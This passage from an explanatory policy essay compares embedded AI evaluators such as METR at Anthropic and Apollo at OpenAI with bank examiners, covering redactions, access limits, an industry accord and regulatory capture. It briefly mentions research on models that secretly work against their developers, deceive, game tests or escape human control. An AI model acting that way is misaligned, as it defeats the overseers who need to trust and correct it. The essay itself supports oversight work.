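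METR's next report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed how much redaction can matter. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

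OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access, but the programme that the company announced on 16 November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
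- METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for misconduct that the company's own tests missed.
- Transluce, a research organisation, has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

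Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the access falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might prevent Apollo from answering its research questions.

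| | US bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Federal law, which makes obstructing an examination a crime | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company |
| Reach | All the bank's affairs | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Selected models, records and staff |
| Publication | Examination reports stay secret, though formal orders are usually public | METR publishes, subject to Anthropic's redactions | Apollo publishes, subject to redactions that OpenAI may request |
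| Response to a serious problem | Order changes, fine the bank, or start proceedings to remove managers | Warn the company and publish | Warn the company and publish |

If a bank withholds its chat logs, its supervisor can order it to produce them and penalise it for refusing, but if an AI developer withholds a document, an evaluator can only complain. Evaluators can tell the public much more than bank examiners can. However, publication is their only real sanction, so a company's right to redact limits them far more than it would limit an examiner.

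Governments have mostly relied on consent as well. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The EU has gone further with the AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to investigate compliance or serious risks, and fine a provider that refuses. This power resembles a bank examiner's, but it covers individual investigations rather than a permanent presence inside the company. In December 2025 New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on large AI developers, with agreed changes that included an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial supervisor.

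### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, borrows from the way banks organise themselves. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino, it calls for four layers of protection:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
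3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Banks have long used a similar arrangement called the three lines of defence, in which business units manage their own risks, a separate risk department challenges them, and internal auditors check both. Jonas Schuett proposed it for AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). But banks also have a supervisor outside the three lines that can act if they fail. The accord creates no regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding, and Amodei called it "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws.

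According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies have since agreed to deadlines of 31 December for setting up the internal teams and hiring outside auditors, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. Auditors could therefore start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against. The standards will also matter more than the hiring, because an auditor asked only whether a company has a monitoring system can answer yes without discovering that the system misses most of what it should catch.

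### Arguments for and against bank-style supervision

Supporters argue that outsiders cannot judge a frontier developer from its publications. METR's experience supports them. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and its unpublished examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who stays for a year should also learn which records matter and which assurances to doubt. Bank supervision has the further advantage of covering the whole company. A supervisor that reviewed only new products would miss a model that the developer uses internally and never sells. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, evaluators examined participating companies as a whole, including their most capable internal models, and planned to do so again periodically.

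Peter Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) that detailed rules become outdated quickly when a technology changes this fast, so officials may need access to private information and discretion in responding to it. That discretion also makes it easier for a company to win favourable treatment, a problem known as regulatory capture.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison with bank supervision is false. METR has about 35 employees, accepts free use of AI companies' models, and works in a research centre that also hosts staff from those companies. Anthropic can end the arrangement if it dislikes the results. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and METR takes no cash from the companies it assesses. But Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is still the strongest objection, because an evaluator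 that wants to keep its access has a reason to be agreeable even if nobody asks it to be.

Capture also happens to officials with full legal powers. Before Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history in 2008, examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there in about five years. Senate investigators later found that the agency, which got at least 12% of its revenue from the bank's fees, had not forced the bank to fix them. Congress abolished the agency after the crisis. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he reported in 2009 that its examiners were too deferential to banks.

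Having more supervisory staff did not prevent serious problems at banks. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades in London while the OCC had about 65 examiners on site, more than ten times METR's team at Anthropic. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. It had also gone without a chief risk officer for about eight months of the previous year. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors did not fully understand the bank's weaknesses and were too slow to make it fix the ones they found.

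These failures are a weak argument for leaving developers unsupervised, because the banks would probably not have behaved better without examiners. But they do suggest that access is of little use unless examiners must act on what they find. A supervisor could set a deadline for each serious finding, with an automatic restriction if the company misses it. It could also publish its findings. Supervisors keep bank examinations secret partly because bad news can start a run on deposits. That risk doesn't apply to developers, which hold no deposits, but publishing some details would help attackers.

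A deeper weakness of the comparison is that supervisors knew how to measure Silicon Valley Bank's main risk, although they acted too late. The bank held a large amount of long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and the losses appeared in its published accounts. By contrast, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so people are discussing audits before the science can support them. She also warns that companies may have taught their models to do well on the tests without making them safer.

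In the same October review, METR guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it found the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A bank examiner with such doubts could stop the bank from expanding until it produced better evidence, whereas METR published its doubts and Anthropic could continue.

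Evaluators can do useful work before the science is settled. For example, they can check whether a company's monitoring catches planted misconduct, whether its staff follow its own rules, and whether it reports incidents promptly. These checks resemble much of what bank examiners already do. To make the role more like an examiner's, a law would have to give evaluators access that a company cannot end, and fund them through a charge on all large developers so that no single company controls their income. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
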